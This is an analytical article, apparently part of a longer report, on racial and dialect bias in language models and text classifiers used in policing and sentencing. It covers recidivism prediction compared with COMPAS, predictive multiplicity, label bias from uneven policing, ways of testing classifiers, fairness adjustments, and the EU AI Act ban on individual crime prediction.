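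Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliarity more directly by adding random errors to SAE tweets. The garbled tweets were much harder to predict than AAE but evoked the negative stereotypes only about half as strongly. Appalachian English, spoken mostly by White people, also evoked them about half as strongly as AAE, and Indian English had no significant effect. An invented error, "he am going", had no effect either. Larger models predicted AAE better than smaller ones but tended to associate it more strongly with the stereotypes. These results are good evidence that unfamiliarity is not the whole explanation, at least for GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the only models tested on garbled text and other dialects.

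In the courtroom experiments, the gap between AAE and SAE in convictions was larger with translated pairs (8.5 percentage points) than with unrelated tweets (2.7), but the gap in death sentences was smaller (3 points compared with 8.5). The gaps in the translated pairs cannot come from differences in topic, but the translations are imperfect. One replaces a slur that Black speakers often use among themselves with "guy", and another turns "Why you trippin" into "Why are you overreacting?", which is more formal as well as more standard. Some of the measured effect of dialect may therefore come from swearing or informality.

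Two other studies share this weakness. Kondapally and colleagues used the same pairs, and Abdullah and Orji took their SAE and AAE sentences from the same collection. Agreement among the three studies is therefore less independent than it looks. Törnberg used separate texts and Dorn and colleagues used real tweets, which partly makes up for this.

| Study | What the models judged | Control for content |
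|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Conviction, death sentence, character traits | Translated pairs, plus unrelated tweets |
| Törnberg | Anger, toxicity, education, hireability | Texts written in both dialects |
| Kondapally and colleagues | Aggression, rudeness and ten other traits | Translated pairs |
| Abdullah and Orji | Traits of tenants, neighbours and roommates | The same sentences in four varieties |
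| Dorn and colleagues | Anger and other emotions | None, but AAE speakers supplied the reference labels |

Hofmann and colleagues ran the only one of these studies in which models made decisions about crime. The 2026 studies indicate that newer models probably also judge AAE more harshly on related traits, but they do not show how large the gap in judgments of criminality would be.

### Predicting rearrest

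Developers can also give a language model the facts of a case and ask whether the person will offend again. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo on 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each prompt gave the defendant's age, gender, charge and criminal record, and asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years. Half the tests also stated race. The study compared the models' answers with arrest records, scores from the commercial tool COMPAS, and the majority answer of 20 lay people per defendant.

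The language models were no better than the lay people and, on average, under two percentage points less accurate than COMPAS. The best came close to COMPAS only when the prompt stated the defendant's race. About 48% of the defendants were rearrested. The lay people and COMPAS predicted roughly that share, but every language model predicted more. The models overpredicted rearrest most for Hispanic defendants, then White, then Black defendants. They still predicted rearrest almost 50% more often for Black defendants than for the others, partly because Black defendants had a higher recorded rearrest rate.

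The models were about as accurate as COMPAS but agreed with it on only 60% to 67% of defendants, whereas they agreed with the lay people on 83% to 87%. Replacing COMPAS with a language model would therefore change the prediction for many people without improving overall accuracy. Adding the COMPAS score to the prompt made the models more accurate and led them to predict fewer rearrests.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects. When Mallari and colleagues told the models to ignore protected characteristics and added that discrimination was illegal, GPT-4o mostly improved or stayed the same, but Llama predicted far fewer rearrests. Mistral became more accurate for White defendants and less accurate for Black ones. Adding a photo, even a blank placeholder, also changed the answers. The researchers attribute this to the presence of an image, but the prompts with photos also gave the model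 the role of a judge, which could have caused the change instead.

Evidence is mixed on whether stating a person's race changes a model's accuracy. Mallari and colleagues found that it could change accuracy considerably, raising it for some models and groups and lowering it for others. They contrast this with an earlier study by Ganguli and colleagues, in which adding race to the prompt did not significantly change a language model's accuracy on COMPAS data.

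These comparisons treat rearrest as the correct answer, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai consider it a biased stand-in for reoffending. Matching COMPAS's accuracy is therefore a weak reason to use a language model. The defendants' data have also been public since 2016, so the models' pretraining data may include some of the answers, and the models might do worse on new cases.

The prompts described every defendant in the researchers' own standard English, so the study could not detect dialect bias. A police force that gave a model both a person's criminal record and their messages would need to test the two together, for example by keeping the record fixed and changing only the dialect of the messages.

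## Testing the trained classifier

Developers can test a trained classifier in six ways. It makes sense to start with the tests that need only data they already have, before those that need experts or new texts. The table shows what each test can reveal about the training data, the classes and the outcome.

| Test | Training data | Classes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on held-out data | Too few examples | A class too vague to learn | Nothing |
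| Error rates by group | Worse results for one group, if the labels are right | Kinds of text that the classifier handles badly | Nothing |
| Influential words | Shortcuts, such as a place name | Words typical of only one part of a mixed class | A hint, if the words point to heavily policed places |
| Small edits | Proof that a word or a dialect changes the answer | Nothing | Nothing |
| Fresh expert reading | Wrong labels | Texts that fit no class | Little, because readers see the text but not the offence |
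| Another place or year | People or texts missing from the sample | Classes that depend on local law or slang | A hint, if results change with policing |

### Scores on held-out data

A low score on held-out texts may mean that the classifier had too few examples or that a class is too vague to learn. A high score means only that the classifier reproduces the labels, because the held-out texts normally come from the same sources as the training texts and have the same annotators.

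The score also doesn't measure how much one person's result depends on chance. Training starts from arbitrary weights and takes the examples in random order, so training twice on the same data produces two different classifiers. Suppose each is right about 90 of 100 posts. Their scores are identical, but they could disagree about anywhere from none of the posts, if they make the same ten errors, to 20, if they have no errors in common. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) calls such conflicts between equally good models predictive multiplicity.

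Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how often similarly accurate models disagree about the same person. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. RisCanvi uses 43 structured facts, such as education and age at the first offence, and no free text. They built 78 simple scoring models with about equal accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people, but about 30% of people got conflicting predictions from at least two of the 78.

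The figures for text are similar. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as the original. On average, two versions classified 8.3% of texts differently, and 34% of texts did not get the same answer from all 35.

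Singh and Castillo call the disagreement limited because it mostly concerns people close to the threshold and is far below the theoretical maximum. Gomez and colleagues, who report nearly the same numbers, compare it to a judge flipping a coin. That comparison overstates the disagreement, since on a typical disputed text about 86% of the versions gave one answer and 14% gave the other. Still, the person who wrote such a text can't know that another, equally accurate version would have classified it differently. The disagreement was also uneven, affecting about 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people and 30% of those attacking women or men. It included some texts on which all the human annotators had agreed.

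Predictions can depend on chance in the training labels as well as on the random seed. *Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) estimates how far a person's predicted probability could move if the training labels had turned out differently, and finds that it often moves further for certain groups.

A developer can train a threat detector ten times and record which posts it classifies differently from one run to the next. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that European law requires providers of high-risk systems to give information about performance for specific individuals, and that comparing models in this way can provide it. Even when the models agree, they can be wrong, because they learn the same mistakes from the same labels.

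Singh and Castillo propose settling conflicts between models in the prisoner's favour, by using the lowest risk score any of them gives. Compared with a typical single model from an earlier stage of their work, this would wrongly flag about 200 fewer of the people released in 2019 and miss about 77 more who reoffended.

### Error rates by group

To compare error rates between groups, a developer has to know each author's group, which posts rarely include. One solution is to infer it from dialect. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) used tweets that an earlier project had matched with census figures for the places they came from. It selected users whose language was, on average, at least 80% typical of Black or of White neighbourhoods according to a statistical model. This gave 1.1 million tweets for the Black neighbourhood set and 14.5 million for the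 White one.

Some of these users will belong to a different group from the one their language suggests, and the method leaves out people who mix dialects. The tweets also have no labels for threats, so a developer can compare only how often the classifier flags each set until someone labels a sample. The developer can then estimate false positive rates, but small samples give imprecise estimates. If the classifier flags 12 of 200 harmless posts in one dialect, the true rate could be from about 3% to 10%.

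The result also depends on which groups the testers think to check. The Swedish hate crime model, for example, did well on most flagged reports but poorly on crimes against the Sámi. Zhang and Neill (2017), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, search combinations of attributes instead of naming the groups in advance. Four attributes with five values each already allow more than 900,000 groups, so their method looks for the group whose outcomes differ most from the predictions. It then repeats the search on simulated data without bias to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

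A test on 6,172 defendants with scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, showed no significant bias by race. But for one group of 202 women charged with misdemeanours, a model based on COMPAS scores and the number of earlier offences predicted that 38% would reoffend, while records show that only 21% did. The group included only women with scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. This odd selection suggests that the group was partly a product of chance, so the finding needs to be checked on new data.

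### What a test on records cannot show

The scores and error rates described so far all compare the classifier's output with the labels. If the labels are crime records, these tests cannot show whether the police miss more offenders in one group than in another.

The two invented groups from the earlier example each have 10,000 people, including 1,000 offenders. The police have recorded 200 of the offenders in group A and 400 in group B, and nobody innocent has a record. One classifier flags exactly the people with a record. Another, which no developer could build, flags exactly the offenders.

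| | Flags recorded people: A | Flags recorded people: B | Flags all offenders: A | Flags all offenders: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 200 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recall on the records | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision on the records | 100% | 100% | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate on the records | 0% | 0% | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| Share of offenders found | 20% | 40% | 100% | 100% |

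When tested against the records, the classifier that flags recorded people appears to be perfect and to treat the groups equally, but it finds 20% of the offenders in group A and 40% of those in group B. The classifier that finds every offender appears inaccurate and unfair in the same test, so a developer who compared the results would reject it.

The police would also have 200 and 400 records if they caught 20% of offenders in both groups and group B had 2,000 offenders. The classifier that flags recorded people would then treat the groups equally, and its results on the records would be the same as before. No calculation that uses only the predictions and the records can distinguish these two situations.

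A small amount of undetected crime could make a real tool, COMPAS, fail a common fairness test that it otherwise passes. The test, called calibration, requires that Black and White defendants with the same score be rearrested equally often. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) calculated how many White defendants would have to have reoffended without being caught for COMPAS to fail. Twenty would be enough if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10. If no more than a tenth of the reoffenders at any score had escaped arrest, it would take 30.

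Hidden crime can also make a tool look biased when it isn't. A tool that Fogliato and colleagues built from Pennsylvania sentencing data seemed to overestimate the risk that White offenders would reoffend. The apparent bias would vanish if 1,001 White reoffenders, or 6.9% of the total, had gone uncaught. Like the previous calculation, this one treats the records of Black defendants as complete, so it measures only how much more hidden reoffending there would have to be among White people than among Black people. Both calculations also assume that the hidden reoffenders are wherever they would change the result most, and nobody knows whether they are. But any developer can do the same calculation and report how much hidden crime it would take to overturn a finding of fairness.

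*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) measured the problem in a task where correct labels were available. Programs had to mark out parts of images, and the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the labels. When they raised corruption from 50% to 75% in one dataset, the gap between groups seemed to shrink from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, but it grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the correct labels.

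Ceccon and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside data. A classifier usually separates positive from negative cases less accurately in a group with many wrong labels, and their measure of this difference between groups rose when they deliberately switched labels. The measure would be zero for the two invented groups, though, because in both, the classifier perfectly separates people with a record from people without one. Detecting that kind of bias requires evidence from outside the police, such as a survey of victims.

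### Influential words

Some tests examine how the classifier reaches its answers. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*, tested the 2018 model that sorts tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago into aggression, loss and other. They hid one word of a tweet at a time and recorded how far the aggression score fell. If hiding "glock", a kind of pistol, lowered a score from 0.8 to 0.3, the word's influence would be 0.5.

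The model had marked 419 tweets as aggression. Curse words and words like "dead" often had the most influence, as one would expect. But the most influential word was "a" in 15 tweets and "on" in 24. After including similar words, such as "into" and "of", the researchers concluded that the model relied heavily on them more than 10% of the time. This was probably because the training data held only a few hundred aggressive tweets, so a common word could appear more often in them by chance.

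Hiding words can give misleading results because the model was not trained on sentences damaged in this way. The researchers therefore removed the *least* influential word from each tweet and ran the test again. The top-ranked word stayed the same in 379 of the 419 tweets, so the ranking was fairly stable.

A list of influential words is useful only to someone who can tell which words are suspicious. "On" is easy to spot, but recognising a street name, a rapper's nickname or the name of a dead friend takes local knowledge. The list should also show whether each word raises or lowers the score, which the ranking in the dialect check by Murthy and colleagues does not.

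### Small edits

If a classifier relies on "a", adding the word to a tweet should sometimes change its answer. Zhong and colleagues inserted "a" into each labelled tweet at the point where a language model scored it as most natural, and kept the 800 tweets in which it fitted best. The classifier's answer changed from "not aggressive" to "aggressive" in 3.3% of them. For "on", the figure was 4.5%.

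A few of these changes may have been corrections, because the 800 could include aggressive tweets that the model had missed. Experts also judged only seven of 18 edited tweets to be natural, compared with 14 of 18 real ones. Even so, a word that means nothing by itself should hardly ever make a tweet aggressive.

These results show that the model is unreliable, but not necessarily biased. People in every group write "a" and "on", so the errors might affect every group equally. "Da", a dialect spelling of "the", is more worrying, though inserting it changed only 1.1% of answers.

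Editing a text to see whether the classifier's output changes doesn't require knowing the right label, only that the edit should make no difference. *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* applied this test to police narratives from Boston, changing the demographic details of the people described, and found limited evidence of bias. The test covers only the details that testers choose to change, and it can't detect an error that affects all versions of a text equally, such as a wrong label for a whole type of post.

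### Training on the words that experts chose

Zhong and colleagues could have deleted "a" and "on" from the data, but they suspected that the model had other faults. They asked experts to highlight, in each tweet labelled "aggression", the smallest set of words that made it aggressive. The experts found such words in 274 of the 329 tweets and inferred the aggression from context in the others. The researchers then built a different kind of model, which gives each word an attention weight, and trained it with a penalty for putting weight on words the experts had not highlighted.

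To check whether the models relied on the same words as the experts, the researchers counted how many words in a tweet influenced the model more than any word the experts had highlighted. They call this count the rationale rank. If the experts highlighted only "glock" but two other words influenced the model more, the rank is 2. A rank of 0 means that the most influential word was one the experts had highlighted.

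The F-score in the next table is the average of the F1 scores for the three classes. The last six rows show how often inserting a word changed the answer to "aggressive".

| | 2018 model | New design, no highlighting | New design, with highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-score | 69.4 | 68.0 | 69.8 |
| Mean rationale rank | 1.42 | 1.73 | 0.86 |
| Tweets with rank 0 | 54% | 50% | 69% |
| "a" | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
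| "on" | 4.5% | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| "da" | 1.1% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| "into" | 2.7% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| "of" | 2.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| "that" | 0.9% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The F-score rose by only 0.4 points from the 2018 model to the final one, so a developer who looked only at this score would have seen little reason to switch. The fairest comparison is between the two versions of the new design, where highlighting halved the mean rank and reduced the changes for all six words. Compared with the 2018 model, the final model did slightly worse on "that" and on "da", the only word in the list with a clear link to dialect.

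The improvement in rank makes the model look a little better than it is, because the researchers trained it to attend to the kind of words on which the measure is based. The measure also covers only tweets with highlighted words, and experts had labelled all of those tweets aggressive. It therefore does not show why the model flags harmless tweets, which made up more than half of the 2018 model's flags. The insertion test is better evidence that the model had changed in a useful way, since the researchers did not train it on edited tweets.

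### A fresh expert reading

While they were highlighting, the experts reread 39 of the 329 "aggression" tweets, or 12%, as not aggressive. One of these tweets cursed the police and the system, and ended with a middle finger and a sad face. The experts decided that it mainly expressed loss, because somebody close to the author had recently been arrested on a drug charge.

Zhong and colleagues kept scoring against the old labels to make the comparison with the 2018 model fair. Against those labels, a model that agreed with the experts' new view of all 329 tweets would have a recall of only 88%. Differences of a point or two between models mean little when the labels are this uncertain.

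The experts reread only tweets that already had the "aggression" label, so they could find harmless tweets in that class but not aggressive ones among the 3,873 labelled "other". A better design would give readers a random mix of texts from all the classes and hide both the old label and the classifier's prediction, since either could sway them. It would also let readers record that a text fits none of the classes, which can reveal that a class is missing.

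Experts also need more than the text. Of the 181 aggressive tweets for which they could still judge this, 107 required outside information, such as earlier posts or news reports. For many of the other aggressive tweets, Twitter's access rules had made that information unavailable. Experts should therefore read the tweets soon after collection, while the surrounding posts still exist. However much context they have, they can correct a label such as "threatens someone" but usually not one such as "committed an offence".

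### Another place or year

A classifier that has learned patterns specific to one sample may fail on another. When Murthy and colleagues tested theirs on a different circle of friends, its recall halved. Testing on data from other places and years shows how far the results generalize.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, applied a method from Boston to a British police force's records to find signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness. They trained a small language model on 10,000 answers that GPT-4o mini had given about Boston police reports, then ran it on 2,977 of the British force's incident logs. Control room staff and officers write these logs in shorthand while events unfold.

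The model's answers changed from one run to the next, so the researchers ran every text five times. Even the combined answers included more signs of vulnerability than human readers found. After correcting for this with a large amount of human reading, the researchers estimated that about one incident in five involved mental ill health. They consider the corrected totals defensible, but they think the model's errors on individual incidents are too frequent and unpredictable for it to be used in most operational decisions. The move from Boston may not be the only cause of the errors, because the model was small and the force had blanked out 6.9% of the words to protect privacy.

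Testing a classifier on data from a later year can reveal problems that a random split would miss. Singh and Castillo trained their prison models on releases from 2010 to 2018 and tested them on releases from 2019. The basic version's accuracy fell from 76% on the training data to 65% on the 2019 releases, and its false positive rate rose from 26% to 43%.

The way they had to build the training set explains part of this. They counted people as non-reoffenders only after five years without a new crime that led back to prison. For releases from 2015 onwards, they could therefore include people who had already reoffended but not those who hadn't. As a result, about 55% of the people in the training set were reoffenders, compared with 29% of those released in 2019. If they had split the training data at random, both parts would have had too many reoffenders and the test would not have revealed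 the problem.

The gap between groups changed even more. The largest difference in false positive rates between any two groups was 30 percentage points on the training data but 2.5 on the later year's data. A developer who measured fairness on only one of these sets would have badly misjudged it on the other.

When a classifier's results change in a new place, the cause may be different texts, different law or different policing. Experts can help separate these causes by reading a sample of texts from both places. If the classifier agrees with the experts equally well in both places but matches crime records much less well in one, the places probably differ in how police record crime rather than in how people write.

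## Deciding whether to correct, restrict or abandon the classifier

A developer who finds a bias in testing can correct the classifier, restrict its uses, or abandon it. Correction is usually the obvious first step, but the right remedy depends on the problem, and some problems have no good remedy.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

| Problem | Remedy | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
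| The harmless texts come from other places or years than the criminal ones | Collect new harmless texts from the same sources | Wrong labels |
| The data hold few texts by one group | Collect more, or give the existing ones more weight | Wrong labels |
| Annotators misread a dialect or slang | Have people who know it relabel the texts | Texts missing from the sample |
| One class mixes texts that need different responses | Split the class, or ask separate questions | A shortage of examples for the rarer parts |
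| The recorded outcome reflects policing | Label the text instead of its author, or predict a narrower offence that police record more evenly | Offences that leave no trace in the data |

Extra weight is easy to apply, but it adds no information. If the data hold 20 harmless posts in a dialect and the developer counts each of them ten times, the classifier still learns from the slang of at most 20 writers. Collecting more posts works better, unless the annotators misread them. If annotators mistake 15% of the harmless posts in a dialect for threats, collecting 2,000 such posts instead of 200 raises the number of wrong labels from 30 to 300, and the classifier learns the same mistake more reliably.

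Expert readers are scarce, so they should relabel the test set before the training set. If the test labels still contain the old mistakes, a classifier that stops repeating them will score lower, and the developer may reject a good correction.

A tool with a narrower outcome, such as detecting offers of forged documents, will miss most of what a "criminal text" detector was supposed to find, but readers can at least check its answers.

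### Dividing by the detection rate

These remedies do little for a developer who must predict offending but has only arrest data. A developer who knows the probabilities of detection can correct both individual scores and a group's recorded rate by dividing them by those probabilities.

Suppose a classifier scores a person in group A at 0.03 and a person in group B at 0.05. If police detect 20% of offenders in A and 40% in B, dividing each score by the group's detection rate gives corrected scores of 0.15 and 0.125, so the person in A now ranks above the person in B.

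Suppose the developer has only a rough survey, which puts the detection rate in group B between 25% and 50%. The corrected score for the person in B could then be between 0.10 and 0.20. The other person's score of 0.15 is within that range, so the developer can't tell which of them is more likely to have offended.

Correcting a group's recorded rate by its average detection rate can mislead even when the average is right. Suppose group B lives on two streets of equal size where 10% of people offend, and police detect 60% of offenders on one street and 20% on the other. The recorded rates are 6% and 2%. If the texts reveal the street, dividing by the average detection rate of 40% gives 15% and 5%, a threefold difference between people who offend equally often. The correction also assumes that no innocent person has a record. If police also arrest 1% of the innocent people in group B, its recorded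 rate rises from 4% to 4.9%, and the corrected rate is about 12% instead of 10%.

Ceccon and colleagues note that several published methods for correcting label bias depend on simplifying assumptions of this kind. A developer can at least run the correction with the lowest and the highest plausible detection rates. The uncertainty about the rate hardly matters if the corrected classifier flags the same people both times. Otherwise, the developer has to guess which result to use.

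### What a fairness adjustment costs

Another option is to force the classifier to flag equal shares of each group. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai doubt that the resulting loss of accuracy matters. They argue that a fairness adjustment does not reduce public safety if it removes no more than the bias in the arrests. They estimate that COMPAS gives Black people scores 12% to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people. A simple model trained on the same data widened the gap, with Black people going from about 2.1 to about 2.7 times as likely as others to get a high-risk rating.

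The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the "if". Cofone and Khern-am-nuai concede that an adjustment could correct too much or too little, and their results appear to show overcorrection. The table gives their counts for 621 Black people and 623 others, before and after they required equal shares.

| | Black, before | Black, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
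| Flagged as high risk | 218 | 14 | 82 | 9 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| Rearrested, not flagged | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |

The adjusted model treats the groups alike by flagging almost nobody. It also misses 47 more people outside the Black group who were later rearrested, and bias against Black people in arrests can't account for those rearrests. A different rule, which aims for equal error rates, is less drastic. Under that rule, the model flags 156 Black people and 63 others.

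The article uses "false positive" in two opposite senses, and these counts use the sense in its conclusion. Under the other sense, 58% of the Black people and 71% of the others would have been rearrested, the reverse of the usual pattern in COMPAS data.

The 12% to 19% figure is also less certain than it looks. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they controlled for criminal history, but their summary of the variables contains no count of earlier offences, so part of the gap could come from differences in people's records. An adjustment that suits drug arrests may also be wrong for arrests for violence, which seem to be less biased by race.

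So making a classifier fairer does not always harm society. Whether a particular adjustment does depends on how biased the arrests are, which is unknown, and the division fails for the same reason.

### The case for refusal

Some researchers conclude that nobody should build certain classifiers at all. Their reasoning, applied to crime, comes down to four premises:

1. Nobody can observe the intended outcome, such as whether each person has offended or will offend.
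2. The recorded outcome that stands in for it misses by different amounts in different groups, and the records do not reveal by how much.
3. A wrong answer can cost a person their liberty.
4. Officials should not take away liberty on the basis of a tool whose errors they cannot measure.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is stronger for drug offences than for violence, and whether the third holds depends on how the classifier is used. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth.

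Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020), in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, discuss a program that Chen and colleagues trained on Chinese court records to predict charges and prison terms. The records give the sentence in every case, but nobody can observe what the just sentence would have been. The labels are the decisions of court officials. Research in other countries has found demographic bias in such decisions, but the original paper gives no details about the officials. Chen and colleagues also removed only the defendants' first names, which left some people identifiable. If a court later clears one of them, the dataset will still imply guilt.

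Chen and colleagues suggested that judges use the predictions to check other judges' sentences. Leins and colleagues ask how much weight a judge should give the predictions, and say that algorithms arguably should not be used at all for decisions about a person's freedom. They do not explain why a prediction that a judge may ignore is worse than no prediction. One possible reason is that a program trained on past sentences pulls unusual sentences towards the average, including those in which a judge departed from an unfair habit.

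In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a longer argument about a narrower set of systems. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then making a decision about that individual based on the prediction. This definition covers a program that predicts a return to prison from residents' messages, if staff act on the scores, but not Chen's program, which imitates past judgments.

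Wang and colleagues raise seven objections. The examples here apply them to the messages.

| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A high risk of relapse does not tell staff whether counselling would help |
| What matters is hard to measure | Some people return to prison for a missed appointment |
| The training data rarely match the place of use | Residents elsewhere write about different rules and use different slang |
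| Social outcomes are hard to predict | An AUC of about 0.70 leaves many people misjudged |
| Adjusting the algorithm can't fix gaps between groups | Equal shares of flags do not reveal who was wrongly flagged |
| A real chance to appeal uses up the time saved | Somebody has to explain a score built from hundreds of messages |
| People change their behaviour to suit the measure | Residents learn to write cheerful notes |

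They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, picked eight applications for their importance, and found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight. This suggests that clever redesign seldom avoids the objections, but a sample chosen that way does not prove that they apply everywhere.

To show how odd it is to base decisions about people on predictions of their behaviour, Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of who will crash. Teenagers from poorer neighbourhoods fail more often, families move house to improve their scores, and those who fail can't find out why. The researchers think most real applications are no better and that people have got used to them.

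Wang and colleagues presume such a system illegitimate unless its developer can justify how it avoids the flaws, whereas until now critics have had to prove harm. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) offer a practical way to start, in which developers answer a series of questions about whether the task is legitimate and the data suitable, and record their answers.

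### Three replies

Judges and police officers have many of the same faults as the classifier. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a study of Virginia judges who had access to a risk tool, in which Black defendants got sentences 12% to 24% longer than White defendants with the same risk score. If the judges had followed the tool strictly, far fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have increased slightly. Premise 4, applied consistently, would rule out the judges as well.

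For this reason Liu and colleagues want people to compare a tool with what officials would do without it. New Jersey introduced algorithmic risk assessment for defendants awaiting trial in 2017, and they report that pretrial detention has since fallen by 67%. But they warn that other reforms often accompany such tools, which makes it hard to say what caused the fall. California's voters rejected a similar proposal.

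The argument that human officials are also biased is a good reply to anyone who measures a tool against perfection. But it does not show that any particular tool is better than the officials it would assist, and the text classifiers described so far have not been compared with them. Scale also matters, because a biased classifier affects everyone whose texts it processes, not just the people one prejudiced officer would meet.

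The next reply is that people can inspect a classifier. In an afternoon, a developer can give a program the same message in two dialects a thousand times and count how often it flags each version, which nobody could do with a police officer. This is a real advantage, but such tests show how the program reacts to wording, not how often it is wrong about who offends. They also require access to the program, and the COMPAS formula is a trade secret. Leins and colleagues cite Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 warning that when many people build a system, nobody is clearly responsible for it, and people tend to blame the computer.

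Some uses involve no decisions about individuals, so premise 3 does not apply to them. Wang and colleagues exclude programs that choose areas to patrol from their argument for this reason, but they add that a system outside their definition is not automatically legitimate. These programs still affect individuals, because officers stop people in the areas they are sent to.

### The same flags in four uses

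Take a classifier that flags 1,000 authors, of whom 300 have really threatened somebody. What happens to the other 700 depends on the use.

| Use | What the 700 may face | What the use needs |
|---|---|---|
| Crime statistics | Nothing, if nobody acts on single flags | People who read a random sample and correct the total |
| Offers of help | An unnecessary visit and some loss of privacy | Freedom to decline, and a list that police cannot see |
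| Leads for police | An officer reads the post and may question or watch its author | Independent evidence before anyone acts |
| Decisions about a person | Detention or a refusal of parole | Proof that decisions improve for every group |

Producing statistics is the easiest use of a classifier to defend, because readers can correct a total without settling every case. The Swedish hate crime model and the British work on vulnerability in incident logs can both be used this way. But the correction has to be made separately for each group. Suppose a classifier flags 500 texts in each of two dialects as threats, with a precision of 40% in dialect A and 20% in dialect B. The flags are then correct for 200 texts in dialect A and 100 in dialect B. Applying the overall precision of 30% to both groups would give 150 each, overstating threats by speakers of dialect B by half.

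Using the classifier to offer people help is defensible if its output is used only for that purpose. Chicago's Strategic Subject List was meant to predict who would be involved in shootings. According to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, it turned out to predict arrest instead, and police allegedly treated it as an informal list of suspects. A promise about how people will use a list is therefore a weak restriction. It is safer to keep names out of the output, delete flags after a fixed time and log what officers do with each one.

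The Polish border guard's AI Searcher produces leads, and its precision is acceptable only on search results like those in its test. An officer can quickly discard a bad lead by reading the page, but not by seeing only a name and a colour.

For decisions about a person, the case for refusal is strong. The 700 would lose something that an apology can't restore, and a developer who has only police records can't establish that the losses fall equally on different groups. A score might still help a judge in principle, but the developer should have to show that first.

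### What European law bans and leaves open

The European Union has turned part of this argument into law. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists individual crime prediction among nine prohibited practices, and the ban has applied since February 2025. The ban is narrower than that label suggests, because Article 5(1)(d) covers only AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime *solely* by profiling them or assessing their personality traits or characteristics. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes a narrow exception for people already verifiably linked to criminal activity. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the article does not prohibit all crime forecasting.

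A program that predicts from somebody's messages that they will offend, with no facts connecting them to a crime, probably falls under the ban. A program that marks a web page as an advert for forged passports probably does not, because it describes a text rather than a person's risk, and a count of hate crimes in police reports probably does not either. The answer is less clear if a police force adds one old arrest to a score based on messages. The force could claim that the score no longer rests "solely" on profiling, and it is unclear from the wording alone how much additional evidence is enough.

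The ban can also apply to private companies. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the Commission's example of police asking a company to search bank transactions, communication data and other sources for likely human traffickers. This could fall under the ban if the other conditions are met. According to DLA Piper, the ban can also cover firms that predict crime to meet legal duties, such as anti-money-laundering duties.

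A system that the ban does not cover may still count as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including several in policing, border control and the courts. The rules for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the changes in June. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

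The delay was partly due to late technical standards. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. Ceccon and colleagues point out that the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but does not specify how. A provider might therefore count how many people from each group are in the training data without checking whether the labels are right.
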